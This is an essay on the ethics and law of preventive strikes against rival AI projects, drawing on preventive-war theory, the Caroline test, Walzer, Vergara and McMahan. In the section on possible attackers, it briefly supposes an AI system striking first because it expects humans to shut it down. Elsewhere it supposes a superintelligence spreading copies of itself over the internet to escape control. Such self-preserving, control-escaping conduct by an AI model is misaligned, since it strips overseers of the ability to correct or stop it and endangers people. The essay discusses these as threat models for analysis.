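# Preventive action against rival AI systems and the ethics of preventive war

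## What counts as preventive action against a rival AI?

Preventive action against a rival AI means using force or sabotage to stop a competing AI project, or to shut down a finished system, because of harm it might do later. Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from older arguments about preventive war, in which a state that expects a rival to grow too strong attacks it before it has attacked anyone.

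In a simple case, one country's intelligence service reports that a rival country may finish training a superintelligent system, an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, within a few months. The rival has not attacked anyone or broken a treaty. Nearly all of the training happens in one large data centre, which the generals believe they could disable with a cyberattack or an air strike. They would be attacking a country that has so far only built a computer program, but if they wait, their country might face an opponent it cannot resist, or everyone might face an AI that nobody can switch off.

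In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that such AI is imminent or already exists. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that the options Stokes raises range from cyberattack to strikes on Chinese data centres.

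### Prevention, preemption and defence

Military analysts distinguish prevention from preemption, though everyday speech treats them as the same. In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, Karl Mueller and colleagues call an attack preemptive when the attacker believes that the adversary is about to attack and that striking first is better. Their model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attacker faces a less immediate threat and wants "to fight sooner rather than later", usually because the balance of military strength is shifting in the other side's favour. The study's examples of preventive attack are Israel's raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981 and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Both kinds of attack rely on a forecast of the threat, which defence after an enemy attack does not need.

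A strike on the data centre would be preventive, because the rival is training a model and, as far as anyone knows, plans no attack. If the system were finished and the rival's commanders were hours away from using it to cripple the other country's missile forces, the strike would be preemptive. If the system had already begun to take down the power grid, the strike would be defensive.

According to RAND's summary of the law, genuine preemption is an acceptable use of force in self-defence and prevention usually is not, so governments have a reason to call their attacks preemptive even when they are preventive. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used the word "preemption" for attacks on "rogue states" that were still developing weapons, and it did not commit the United States to waiting until an enemy attack was imminent.

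Mueller and colleagues treat the two kinds of attack as ends of a scale. An attack on a training run with months to go falls towards the preventive end, though how far depends on how one defines imminence. Some writers count a threat as imminent when the last good chance to stop it is about to pass. On that view, an attack on the data centre could move away from the preventive end without the rival doing anything new. The scale doesn't cover attacks made during a war, such as Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, when Iran was already fighting the United States.

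### What the attacker is afraid of

Four terms recur in the debate, and not all writers use them the same way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. CNAS's definition requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires more, namely performance at the level of the most competent humans. Anyone who wants to make AGI the trigger for an attack has to choose between such definitions, which is awkward because a few people hold that AGI has already arrived.

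Superintelligence (ASI) goes well beyond that. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines it in more military terms, as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. Many researchers think the step from AGI to ASI could be short, since an AI that is good at AI research could help build a better one, which could help build a better one still. A few months matter so much in the example because this process could turn a small lead into a very large one before the country behind has time to respond.

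A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) add that the holder must be able to keep this position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could confer such an advantage, because the holder would have to be confident of surviving nuclear retaliation without disastrous losses, which would require several difficult technical achievements at once. Loss of control means that an AI acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.

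These last two terms correspond to different fears. One is that a rival will keep control of a powerful AI and use it to dominate everyone else. The other is that nobody will control the AI.

The fear of domination concerns what people in a rival government would do. Patell and Guest call the extreme version "trampling", in which a state uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They point out that a frightened government could attack even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible, as long as it believes one is possible. It would also have to believe that the rival is on track to get that advantage and would want to use it for trampling. A government that gave each of these three beliefs even odds, and took them to be independent, would put the chance of being trampled at one in eight, a risk few governments would ignore.

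The fear of losing control has little to do with the rival's intentions. The rival's leaders may be peaceful and still build a system that destroys everyone, including themselves. Rendall and colleagues observe that such a system could harm people without being hostile to them, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by consuming resources they need. They also think the only chance to stop a superintelligence intent on thwarting humans would come before it became superintelligent. This favors attacking earlier, when there is less evidence.

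A government may well hold both fears, but they call for different remedies. A credible promise of restraint, of the sort that Patell and Guest explore, might reassure a government that fears domination, but not one that expects the people making the promise to lose control of their AI. The government's reason for attacking also affects whether it can justify building superintelligence itself afterwards. If it bombs a data centre on the grounds that nobody can control superintelligence, it has no justification for finishing its own. If it attacks because it fears domination, it has every reason to finish its own, and the rival will know that.

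### Who might attack, and what they might attack

States are the obvious attackers, and the one that strikes may be ahead in AI development. According to the RAND working paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, war is unlikely in absolute terms, but a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already has AGI might attack one that is about to catch up. Such an attack would be harder to describe as the desperate act of a weak state.

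A company might also attack. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a fictional example in which a robotics company destroys foreign spy drones approaching its facilities. This looks like ordinary defence, but the company then goes further and launches an unauthorised counterattack on drone facilities abroad. It ends up fighting its own government as well. Outsiders may not distinguish a company from its government. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A foreign government that thinks this way could treat a private company's attack as an act of war by the state and a private data centre as a state target.

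The last possible attacker is an AI system itself. If it attacks on human orders, it is a weapon and the people who gave the orders are the attackers. But it might also act for itself. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side might then have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

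An attacker could target a training project, a running model or the hardware they depend on. Setting back a training project delays a system that is still unfinished. Stopping a running model ends work it is already doing, which may be useful to millions of people. Hardware includes the computing equipment and energy supply that Delaney lists among the possible targets of strikes. Destroying it may not stop the model, because copies may exist elsewhere. A government may have kept a backup at another site, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet.

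### Which measures are force

The measures under discussion range from trade policy to bombing. CNAS recommends keeping American resources and technology out of China's AI development, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. More aggressive measures include sabotage and military strikes. The United Nations Charter forbids states "the threat or use of force" against one another, and most international lawyers take this to mean armed force, which excludes economic pressure. They tend to judge cyberattacks by their scale and effects, considering whether the damage resembles that of a physical attack.

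| Measure | What it does to the rival | Is it force? |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits on chips and other technology | Slows the project by denying it inputs | No |
| Theft of the rival's technology | Narrows the lead and leaves the rival's system working | No |
| Cyberattack that corrupts software or data | Delays training or stops a model, with no physical damage | Disputed |
| Cyberattack that physically wrecks equipment | Takes hardware out of use | Yes, on the usual view, if the damage is serious |
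| Agents who damage a site from inside | Takes hardware or power out of use | Usually, if the damage is serious |
| Bombing | Destroys the building and may kill the people in it | Yes |

Preventive action covers the last four rows. It includes sabotage that falls short of force, because the attacker still breaks into someone else's property to disable it. Export limits and theft are not preventive action, but they matter to the moral argument because they are less harmful options the attacker could have tried.

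Neither secrecy nor the likely response changes how an action is classified. A hidden explosion is as much a use of force as an announced one. Wilkins quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That may be true, but it is a prediction about the victim's response and doesn't settle whether the attacker had any right to act. Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, have most of this range of actions in mind, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

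### The just war conditions

Just war theory sets moral conditions for going to war and for fighting it. Its defenders disagree with both pacifists, who think no war could meet a plausible moral standard, and realists, who deny that morality applies to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* gives the usual list of conditions for going to war.

The war must have a just cause, meaning that it is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury. A legitimate authority must wage it, and on the traditional view only states qualify, which would rule out the robotics company however good its reasons. That authority must intend to achieve the just cause and not use it as a pretext. A government that destroyed a rival's project mainly to protect its own industry would not meet this condition. The war must also have a reasonable prospect of success, which the generals would have trouble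 showing if the rival could resume training elsewhere within weeks.

The last two conditions are necessity and proportionality, which people often confuse. Proportionality compares the use of force with doing nothing, while necessity, also known as last resort, compares it with everything else that might work. If someone is trying to kill you, killing the attacker would be proportionate, since a life is at stake on each side, but it would be unnecessary and therefore wrong if you could stop the attacker with a blow to the head. To justify a strike on the data centre, the generals must show that it would do less harm than the rival's AI would, and that no treaty, inspection or export limit would have worked.

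Nobody knows these harms in advance, so the comparison has to use probabilities. Let *H* be the harm that the rival's AI might cause, *p* the chance of that harm if nobody intervenes, and *q* the chance that remains after a strike. The expected benefit of striking is (*p* − *q*) × *H*, and the expected harm of the strike, including any war that follows, must not be excessive compared with that benefit. If bombing a data centre would cut the risk of disaster from ten per cent to eight, only the reduction of two percentage points counts as a benefit. Most philosophers also give weight to whether the attacker intends a harm or merely foresees it, and to who is responsible for the threat.

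Other rules govern how a war is fought. Attackers must distinguish civilians from military objectives and aim only at military objectives. They must keep unintended harm to civilians in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means that would achieve it. A data centre that is staffed by civilian engineers and may also run services for hospitals and banks is not obviously a military objective.

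Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the list. In traditional just war theory, as *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) describes it, a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues instead that only necessity and proportionality are strictly required, because a war that fails the other conditions might still be the least awful option available. Training a model is not aggression, so the traditional view may forbid the generals from acting even if action would have the best outcome, unless the danger of future aggression can itself be a just cause. On the Encyclopedia's view, they would still have to work out whether acting is necessary and proportionate.

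## How imminent must a threat be before striking first is allowed?

Even the traditional view, that a state may fight only in response to aggression, lets a state strike first when an attack is so close that it can be treated as having begun. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries about how close the attack must be, usually starting with the British raid on the steamboat Caroline in 1837.

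### The Caroline test

In late 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer, carried men and weapons to them from New York. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen under British authority crossed to the American shore, set fire to the ship at its dock and let the current take it over Niagara Falls. At least one American, Amos Durfee, died.

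Britain called the raid self-defence against a danger that the United States could not or would not deal with, while the Americans called it an unprovoked attack on a neutral country. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that to justify the raid, Britain would have to show that its need to defend itself was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this statement of the law the following year. Waxman (2018) recounts in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that the two men then agreed to disagree about whether the raid met this standard.

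Lawyers now call Webster's formula the Caroline test and cite it for the rule that a state may strike first against an attack that is about to happen. Read literally, the test allows very few first strikes. A government would fail it if it had time for a cabinet meeting, because it then had a moment for deliberation, or if it could have blockaded a port instead of bombing it, because it then had a choice of means.

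The history fits this use of the formula badly. The rebels had invaded Canadian territory weeks before the raid and had shelled the mainland and river shipping, so the militiamen were trying to weaken an attack already under way. Craig Forcese, whose history of the affair Waxman reviews, finds it "astonishing" that lawyers turned the case into a precedent for anticipatory self-defence. Waxman agrees, and admits he made the same mistake. States can take a good rule from a poorly matched case, but the history weakens arguments that depend on Webster's exact words. Forcese and Waxman both think the formula can accommodate a more flexible standard.

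Oakley (2020), a US Army lawyer who teaches at West Point, argues that the test is necessity, and that the imminence of a threat is important but not decisive. If imminence is a separate requirement, a state facing a distant threat must wait, even if waiting will leave it defenceless. But other evidence might also show that force is necessary, if imminence is only evidence of necessity.

### What the UN Charter allows

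In 1945, the United Nations Charter replaced the loose customs of Webster's day with a ban on force. Article 2(4) protects the "territorial integrity or political independence" of every state. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and may keep defending itself until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

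Whether Article 51 permits any first strike depends on how one reads it. Strict readers stress "if an armed attack occurs" and conclude that a state has no right of self-defence until one does. Broader readers stress "inherent". They think the Charter left the older customary right in place, including Webster's formula, and added procedures for cases where an attack has already occurred. Their other argument, made in a treatise quoted in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, is that with modern weapons no state can be expected to wait for a first blow that may destroy its ability to resist. Strict readers can answer that governments judge their own cases, and that an exception they can invoke before anything has happened will soon make the ban ineffective.

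Governments disagree about how imminent a threat must be. Graham (2024) sets out their positions in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, a restatement of the law drafted with a group of international lawyers. Once an attacker has launched a missile, the attack has begun and the victim may respond before it lands, which lawyers call interceptive self-defence. Germany allows roughly this much and regards a strike on an attacker who has not yet started as unlawful. France goes a little further and would act against a cyberattack that was certain and about to begin, if the effects would be serious enough, but it does not recognise preventive self-defence.

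Graham concludes that state practice supports force against an imminent attack, that the meaning of "imminent" is unsettled, and that force against a non-imminent threat is unlawful. To claim self-defence, a state has to point to something the other side has done from which one could infer a specific, identifiable attack. The other side's weapons and presumed intentions are not enough. A government that gets this wrong may itself have used force unlawfully.

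People began trying to broaden the meaning of "armed attack" soon after the Charter was adopted. Graham cites a 1946 report on atomic energy by J. Robert Oppenheimer, David Lilienthal and others, who thought the term should now include certain steps taken before dropping an atomic bomb, which means an armed attack could begin well before any bomber took off.

The Charter provides one lawful route to preventive force, through the Security Council. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Council can authorise military action against "any threat to the peace", even if the threat is not imminent. States may not make that decision alone. Each of the five permanent members has a veto, so the Council could hardly authorise force against the United States or China.

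The terms in this field are confusing because writers use "pre-emptive" in different senses. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, uses "anticipatory" for force against an imminent attack and "pre-emptive" for force against a "particular tangible course of action" that a state thinks will shortly develop into an attack. Military analysts would call the first of these preemption. So when George Brandis, then Australia's Attorney-General, said in 2017 that Australia did not accept "preemptive" self-defence, he was rejecting a doctrine closer to what the analysts call prevention.

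### Walzer's conditions and the war of 1967

In his influential *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer finds Webster's standard too strict. He thinks an older standard, from the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is far too loose. Vattel looked for growth in a neighbour's power, past signs of greed and ambition, and a refusal to give guarantees. Walzer wants a line between the two standards, at what he calls "sufficient threat".

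He means three things by the phrase: the enemy has shown a manifest intent to injure, it has made active preparations that turn this intent into a positive danger, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly magnifies the risk. Boastful speeches and insults do not meet the standard. The military build-up of an ordinary arms race does not meet it either, unless it breaks a limit that the parties have formally or tacitly agreed. Mobilisations, alliances and blockades sometimes count, depending on the context.

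Walzer's test case is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. The crisis began in mid-May, when Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. UN observers quickly confirmed that the reports were false, but Egypt put its forces on maximum alert on 14 May and began a large build-up in the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the UN force there. On 22 May President Nasser announced the closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, which Israel had long said it would treat as a cause for war. A week after that, he declared that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Jordan agreed to put its army under Egyptian command in the event of war, and Syria had already made a similar arrangement. Iraq joined the alliance on 4 June, the day before Israel attacked.

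Walzer finds the intent in Nasser's words and, more importantly, in military moves that served no more limited goal. The troops in the Sinai, the blockade and the alliances were the preparation. The third condition depends on a difference between the two armies. Egypt's long-serving regulars could stay on the border indefinitely, but Israel could match them only by calling up reservists, who could not stay in uniform for long. Unless diplomacy ended the crisis, Israel would have to attack or send its soldiers home and leave itself open to attack at any time. Diplomacy seemed only to deepen Israel's isolation.

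Walzer calls Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt "a clear case of legitimate anticipation", yet he thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war. In his view, Nasser would have been delighted to keep the Straits closed and his army in place without fighting. If that is right, the strike fails the Caroline test, because no attack was about to happen and the Israeli cabinet had time to keep debating its response after the Straits closed. It passes Walzer's test because, in his view, an enemy that deliberately puts a country in serious danger has already harmed it. His general rule is that states may use force against threats of war when failing to do so would seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence.

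The weak point in Walzer's argument is intent. Nasser threatened to destroy Israel only if war broke out, and a leader who hopes to win without fighting intends to coerce, which is not quite the same as intending to attack. Walzer can reply that coercion by a hostile army on the border is injury enough to justify striking first, and that may be true of Israel in 1967. The same claim would be harder to make for a country whose rival had grown menacing but had moved no troops, and Walzer would not make it, since he rejects merely preventive attacks.

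The Six-Day War of 1967 is much less useful as a legal precedent than people often suppose, because Israel claimed to be responding to an attack, not anticipating one. According to *Does the Six Day War Support “Elongated” Imminence?* (2013), an Opinio Juris blog post that draws on the legal scholar Tom Ruys, Israel first told the UN that Egyptian columns, aircraft and artillery had attacked that morning. (Walzer says that the Israelis soon dropped this deception.) Israel later argued that the blockade was itself an act of war, so it no longer mattered who fired first.

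No UN member explicitly endorsed the strike as lawful. Canada, Denmark and several others thought it pointless to assign blame. The Soviet Union, India, Spain and many more condemned Israel. When the Security Council voted on a Soviet paragraph condemning Israel's "aggressive activities", four states supported it, eleven abstained and none voted against. Michael Lewis, whose argument the post criticises, replied that most of the condemning states were following Moscow's lead. That is a fair reason to discount the condemnations, but it doesn't change the fact that no state explicitly endorsed the strike as lawful. The abstentions suggest some sympathy for Israel's position and little desire to make it a general rule.

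### Attempts to loosen the standard

Walzer's conditions depend on the enemy's preparations being visible. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government worried about enemies who might give no visible warning, especially terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction. In its National Security Strategy of 2002, the Bush administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to what these enemies wanted and were able to do. It was prepared to act even when it did not know the time or place of an attack.

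*Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a thesis by a US Air Force major, criticises the strategy for conflating preemption with prevention. Another difficulty is that the strategy relaxed two requirements together, allowing action against attacks that were further off and against attacks that were less certain to come at all. Huntsman notes that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to relax the certainty requirement much further. In Cheney's view, if there was even a one per cent chance that al-Qaeda was getting help from Pakistan to build a weapon of mass destruction, the United States should respond as though it were a certainty. That standard would permit ninety-nine mistaken attacks for every justified one.

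Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, offered something more disciplined in 2012. He published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda, in which the imminence of an attack depends on several factors weighed together:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
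- the likely scale of the attack and the damage it would do if nobody stopped it
- the likelihood of other chances to act effectively with less serious harm to bystanders

The last factor draws on the idea behind the last-window test, under which a threat can be imminent because the chance to stop it is closing. Suppose a government expects an attack in two years, but in two weeks the enemy will move its missiles into bunkers that no bomb can reach. The government would have to wait under the Caroline test because the attack is two years away, but under the last-window test the threat could already be imminent. In 2011, US Justice Department lawyers relied on this reasoning in a paper defending the killing of a US citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader, and they denied that the government needed clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

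American and British officials have since adopted Bethlehem's factors, but the statements Graham cites were about armed groups. A group that has carried out attacks and openly plans more gives its enemies reason to expect another, even if they don't know when. A state that has attacked nobody has no such record, so applying the factors to it extends the principles. Graham reports that even the states that accept some anticipatory self-defence have not agreed on them.

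The obvious objection is that the last-window test just relabels prevention as preemption. Huntsman, who is broadly sympathetic to the test, warns that too broad a notion of imminence would let a country carry out a preventive strike "under a false banner". A more serious problem is that a window can close for reasons unrelated to any plan to attack. If a rival is about to finish a better air-defence system, the chance to bomb anything on its territory will soon be gone, and under the test every threat it might ever pose becomes imminent at once. Governments that start preventive wars nearly always believe that later will be too late, and a test based only on whether they are right about this would permit most of those wars.

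Defenders reply that a closing window was never meant to justify a strike by itself. In Huntsman's version, a commander must justifiably believe that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, that the decision to strike cannot wait, and that striking is part of a proportionate strategy. Brandis likewise required the attacker to be "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" before the victim's last chance to defend itself could matter. Once the victim has good evidence of that commitment, it seems arbitrary to require that the attack also be close in time. Philosophers often illustrate this with a prisoner whose captor has promised to kill her on Friday. If her only chance to overpower him comes on Monday, few people would tell her to wait.

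This reply seems right, but it makes the test much less permissive than it first appeared. Nobody worries much about the four days because the captor has made a threat and is holding her by force. If she were free and unthreatened, and only believed that a neighbour would one day turn violent, the closing window would not justify her striking first. So the last-window test can defend an early strike against an enemy who has decided to attack, but the charge of redefinition holds where the defender has dropped the requirement of commitment or weakened it to a suspicion.

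The choice of definition also affects what soldiers may do. Huntsman imagines a soldier in Afghanistan who sees a man digging a hole beside a road that convoys use and believes the man is planting a bomb. No convoy is coming. An American soldier could shoot, because American rules allow force in response to "hostile intent". British, French and German soldiers could not, because their rules require a threat to be imminent, in the sense of immediate.

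### Is certainty what really matters?

In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara proposes distinguishing preemption from prevention by how certain it is that the other side will commit an unjustified violation of rights, regardless of when. Force against a highly certain violation would count as preemptive even if the violation were far off, while force against an uncertain one would be preventive even if it were near. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, had earlier allowed a state to strike early in rare cases if it had "moral certainty" of a future attack.

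The argument rests on two cases involving imaginary states, Echoa and Echor. In the first, Echoa has intelligence that there is a five per cent chance Echor will attack in three days. In the second, there is a 95 per cent chance of an attack in ten years. In both, Echoa can repel the attack only by striking immediately. If the right to strike first depends on how soon the attack would come, Echoa may strike only in the first case. Vergara thinks these verdicts should be reversed, because it seems wrong to start a war over an attack that will almost certainly never happen, and much less clearly wrong to start one over an attack that almost certainly will.

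Echoa must act now or never in both cases, so the closing window cannot explain the difference between them either. That difference must lie in the threat itself.

Vergara attributes the traditional focus on imminence to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the bias towards the near, our tendency to care less about the further future. Parfit thought we should give events less weight for being uncertain, but not merely for being distant. Near events are usually more certain than distant ones, so imminence is a rough proxy for certainty, and Vergara thinks people have mistaken the proxy for what matters. Vergara doesn't say how much certainty is enough, but points out that defenders of the imminence requirement have never said how soon is soon enough. In practice, one has to judge by signals. Buying a knife is weak evidence that someone is about to stab you, while grabbing for a knife and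 shouting threats is very strong evidence.

The case of the near but doubtful attack supports Vergara well. In nineteen cases out of twenty, Echoa would be starting a war with a country that was never going to attack it. The size of the threat also bears on proportionality. If the attack in three days would kill a million people, and the one in ten years would kill a thousand, a successful strike would avert 50,000 expected deaths in the first case and 950 in the second. Some people will think this enough to justify striking in the first case. But Echor's citizens could still complain that Echoa killed them for something their country would probably never have done, and a larger possible disaster doesn't answer that complaint.

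The likely but distant attack is more troublesome. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify 95 per cent confidence in a war ten years away, given the elections, economic crises and changes of leader that could happen in between. Vergara accepts that such knowledge may be impossible to get, but replies that this practical problem doesn't undermine the distinction itself. That seems fair, but time also affects what else a government can try. Ten years leave room for treaties, alliances and better defences, and the example excludes them only by stipulating that Echoa must strike at once. The remoteness of an attack is therefore evidence about whether striking first is necessary, as well as about how certain the attack is, which gives the traditional view a better defence than Vergara allows.

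Vergara's account also contains a tension between its two main reasons for condemning a war against an unlikely threat. The first is that the other state has not yet violated anyone's rights, so it keeps its right not to be harmed. The second is that attacking on a slim chance is reckless, rather like drunk driving. When the threat is nearly certain, the second reason loses most of its force but the first does not. Ten years before the attack, Echor has violated nobody's rights, and some of the soldiers who would carry it out are still in primary school. Walzer's requirement of manifest intent at least identifies an enemy who is already doing something wrong. Even a very good forecast may not, and whether one could ever justify an attack depends on whether a preventive war can be just.

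These standards differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are:

| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read strictly | An attack that has begun, even if the harm has yet to land | Any strike on an enemy that has not started to attack |
| Caroline test, read literally | An instant and overwhelming need to act, with no alternative and no time to deliberate | Strikes on threats that leave time for talks or milder measures |
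| Walzer's conditions | Manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk | Strikes on a rival that is merely boasting, growing stronger or running an ordinary arms race |
| US strategy of 2002 | A dangerous adversary, even if the time and place of attack are unknown | Very little that is definite |
| Bethlehem's principles | A judgement that weighs immediacy, probability, pattern, scale and remaining chances to act | Nothing by fixed rule, though a likely later chance to act with less harm counts against striking |
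| Last-window test, with commitment | An enemy clearly committed to attacking, and a last chance to defend effectively | Strikes on an uncommitted rival, or while a later chance remains |
| Vergara's certainty account | High certainty of an unjustified violation of rights | Strikes on doubtful threats, however near |

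## Can a preventive war ever be just?

The simplest argument for preventive war is that it can save lives. If a war is coming anyway and would be worse later, fighting it now may be the lesser evil. Suppose a war this year would kill 100,000 people, and a war in ten years, after the enemy has rearmed, would kill a million. If fighting now would rule out the later war, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of the later war was above ten per cent.

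This consequentialist argument judges a war by its expected results. Byrne (2011), reviewing the essay collection *Preemption*, describes a version by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who defends several Israeli first strikes on these grounds and condemns the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Sinnott-Armstrong would allow a preventive war against a rogue state that threatened to use weapons of mass destruction, if an impartial body approved it and reparations were provided for in case the intelligence proved wrong. Posner and Sykes (2004) reach a similar view in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* by modelling how states decide to attack "rogue" states. They argue that widening self-defence beyond imminent threats may be proper under certain conditions.

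### Wars over the balance of power

European rulers routinely reasoned this way when a neighbour grew strong enough to upset the balance of power, the rough equality that kept any one state from dominating the rest. Walzer reduces their case to two claims. The first is that the balance protects everyone's liberty, so it is worth defending even if that means some losses. The second is that fighting before the balance tips means fewer losses than waiting, which only leads to a bigger war at worse odds.

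In his first reply, Walzer accepts that results matter but denies that anyone can calculate them well enough. In the example above, a government that put the chance of the later war at 15 per cent would go to war. If the true chance was three per cent, it would kill 100,000 people to save 30,000. Nobody can reliably tell a three per cent chance of war in ten years from a 15 per cent one. Power also shifts all the time, so states that may fight whenever it shifts against them will always have a reason to fight. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, thought the balance of power had already caused a great many fruitless wars. Even Vattel, who was far more willing than Walzer to permit such wars, conceded that the allies in the War of the Spanish Succession had turned out to be too suspicious of France.

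Walzer's other reply is that killing soldiers who are "the present instruments of an aggressive intention" is very different from killing soldiers who may or may not be a distant danger. The latter are doing nothing wrong when the attack comes, so he rejects any attack that does not respond to something the adversary has deliberately done.

The first reply works well against a loose rule allowing war over shifts in power, but less well against someone who would fight only on excellent evidence of a coming attack. That person can also answer the second reply, because soldiers who are certain to attack next year don't seem quite like bystanders.

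### The case for acting early

McMahan begins *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* with a more careful case for prevention. He observes that many people would accept a preventive war if there was compelling evidence that an enemy would attack unjustly, if later defence would be impossible or bring much greater losses, and if peaceful means had failed or were bound to fail. He also points out that all defence is preventive in one sense, since even someone fighting off an attacker is trying to avert harm that has not yet happened.

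Vergara holds that an attack's imminence matters only as evidence of harm to come. If so, equally good evidence of a later attack should justify force just as well. Even an attack already under way doesn't make harm certain, since the attacker might repent or double over with a kidney stone. McMahan's Paralysis Case is an example of better evidence.

You have an illness that will temporarily paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him explaining the plan to an accomplice, and you find it in his diary, where he has written that the prospect of punishment will not deter him. The police don't believe you, because he used to be a psychiatrist and persuades them that your illness is causing delusions. Only one hospital can keep you alive, so you can't hide. McMahan thinks you may kill him now. The law normally forbids this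 because the police are supposed to make it unnecessary, but here they have failed to protect you.

If that is right, the objection to preventive war seems practical. Governments rarely have evidence as good as the diary, and they usually have other options. But McMahan thinks preventive war also faces an objection of justice, which better evidence would not remove.

### Why good evidence is not enough

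As an example, he asks whether the state may lock up a five-year-old boy for life. The boy has a rare combination of genes, and more than 99 per cent of people who have it become serial killers, whatever treatment they receive. He torments animals and is fascinated by murderers, but he has committed no crime.

Some people will reluctantly say yes, but McMahan argues that even they would be reluctant to call it punishment. They would think of it as a kind of quarantine, in which society harms someone who has done nothing wrong because the danger to others is so great. The boy would have a justified complaint, and the state would owe him compensation, perhaps including great efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible. A convicted murderer in the next cell would have no such claim, because he has made himself liable. Evidence cannot explain the difference, since the evidence that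 the boy will kill may be better than the evidence that the murderer will kill again.

There are two ways to justify harming someone to prevent a future attack. The person may be liable to harm, in which case harming him does not wrong him. If he is not liable, the danger must be much greater, grave enough to override his rights. The consequentialist argument leaves out this difference because it depends only on how many lives are saved and lost, regardless of who has done what.

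Traditional just war theorists must conclude that nobody is liable to attack in a preventive war. On their view, soldiers lose their immunity only by actively threatening people, and soldiers in peacetime barracks threaten nobody. McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, says that if an American soldier walked onto a Swedish army base and killed a soldier there, it would be murder, even though the victim wore a uniform.

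McMahan thinks, contrary to the traditional view of liability, that people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that a person can be responsible for a threat before the attack begins.

### How someone could become liable before attacking

In the clearest case, the person has already committed a wrong. A man with a history of violent jealousy is holding his wife captive. In two days he will leave for a year's military service abroad, and he is convinced that she will be unfaithful while he is gone. She reasonably fears that he will kill her before he leaves. Two days of captivity alone would not justify killing him, but by holding her captive he has also greatly increased the risk to her life. McMahan thinks that the captivity and the danger together could justify her in killing him while he sleeps. A wrong unrelated to the danger, such as cheating on his taxes,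 would not make him liable to be killed.

A state could become liable in the same way. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been violating the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War. That violation would not by itself have justified a war, but it would have made Iraq responsible for the danger the weapons created. As McMahan says, Iraq had no such weapons, and there was no good reason to believe it did.

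A person can also become liable by planning an attack. This is why the enemy in the Paralysis Case differs from the boy. Conspiracy law similarly treats certain preparations for a crime as crimes themselves. McMahan's closest real example is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. An official Iraqi newspaper had said that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and Israel believed that it could not safely bomb the reactor once it was running. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the raid was legitimate, partly because Israel aimed at a building and not at people. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died in the raid, though McMahan wrongly says that it caused no casualties. Their deaths were foreseeable side effects and still need a justification.

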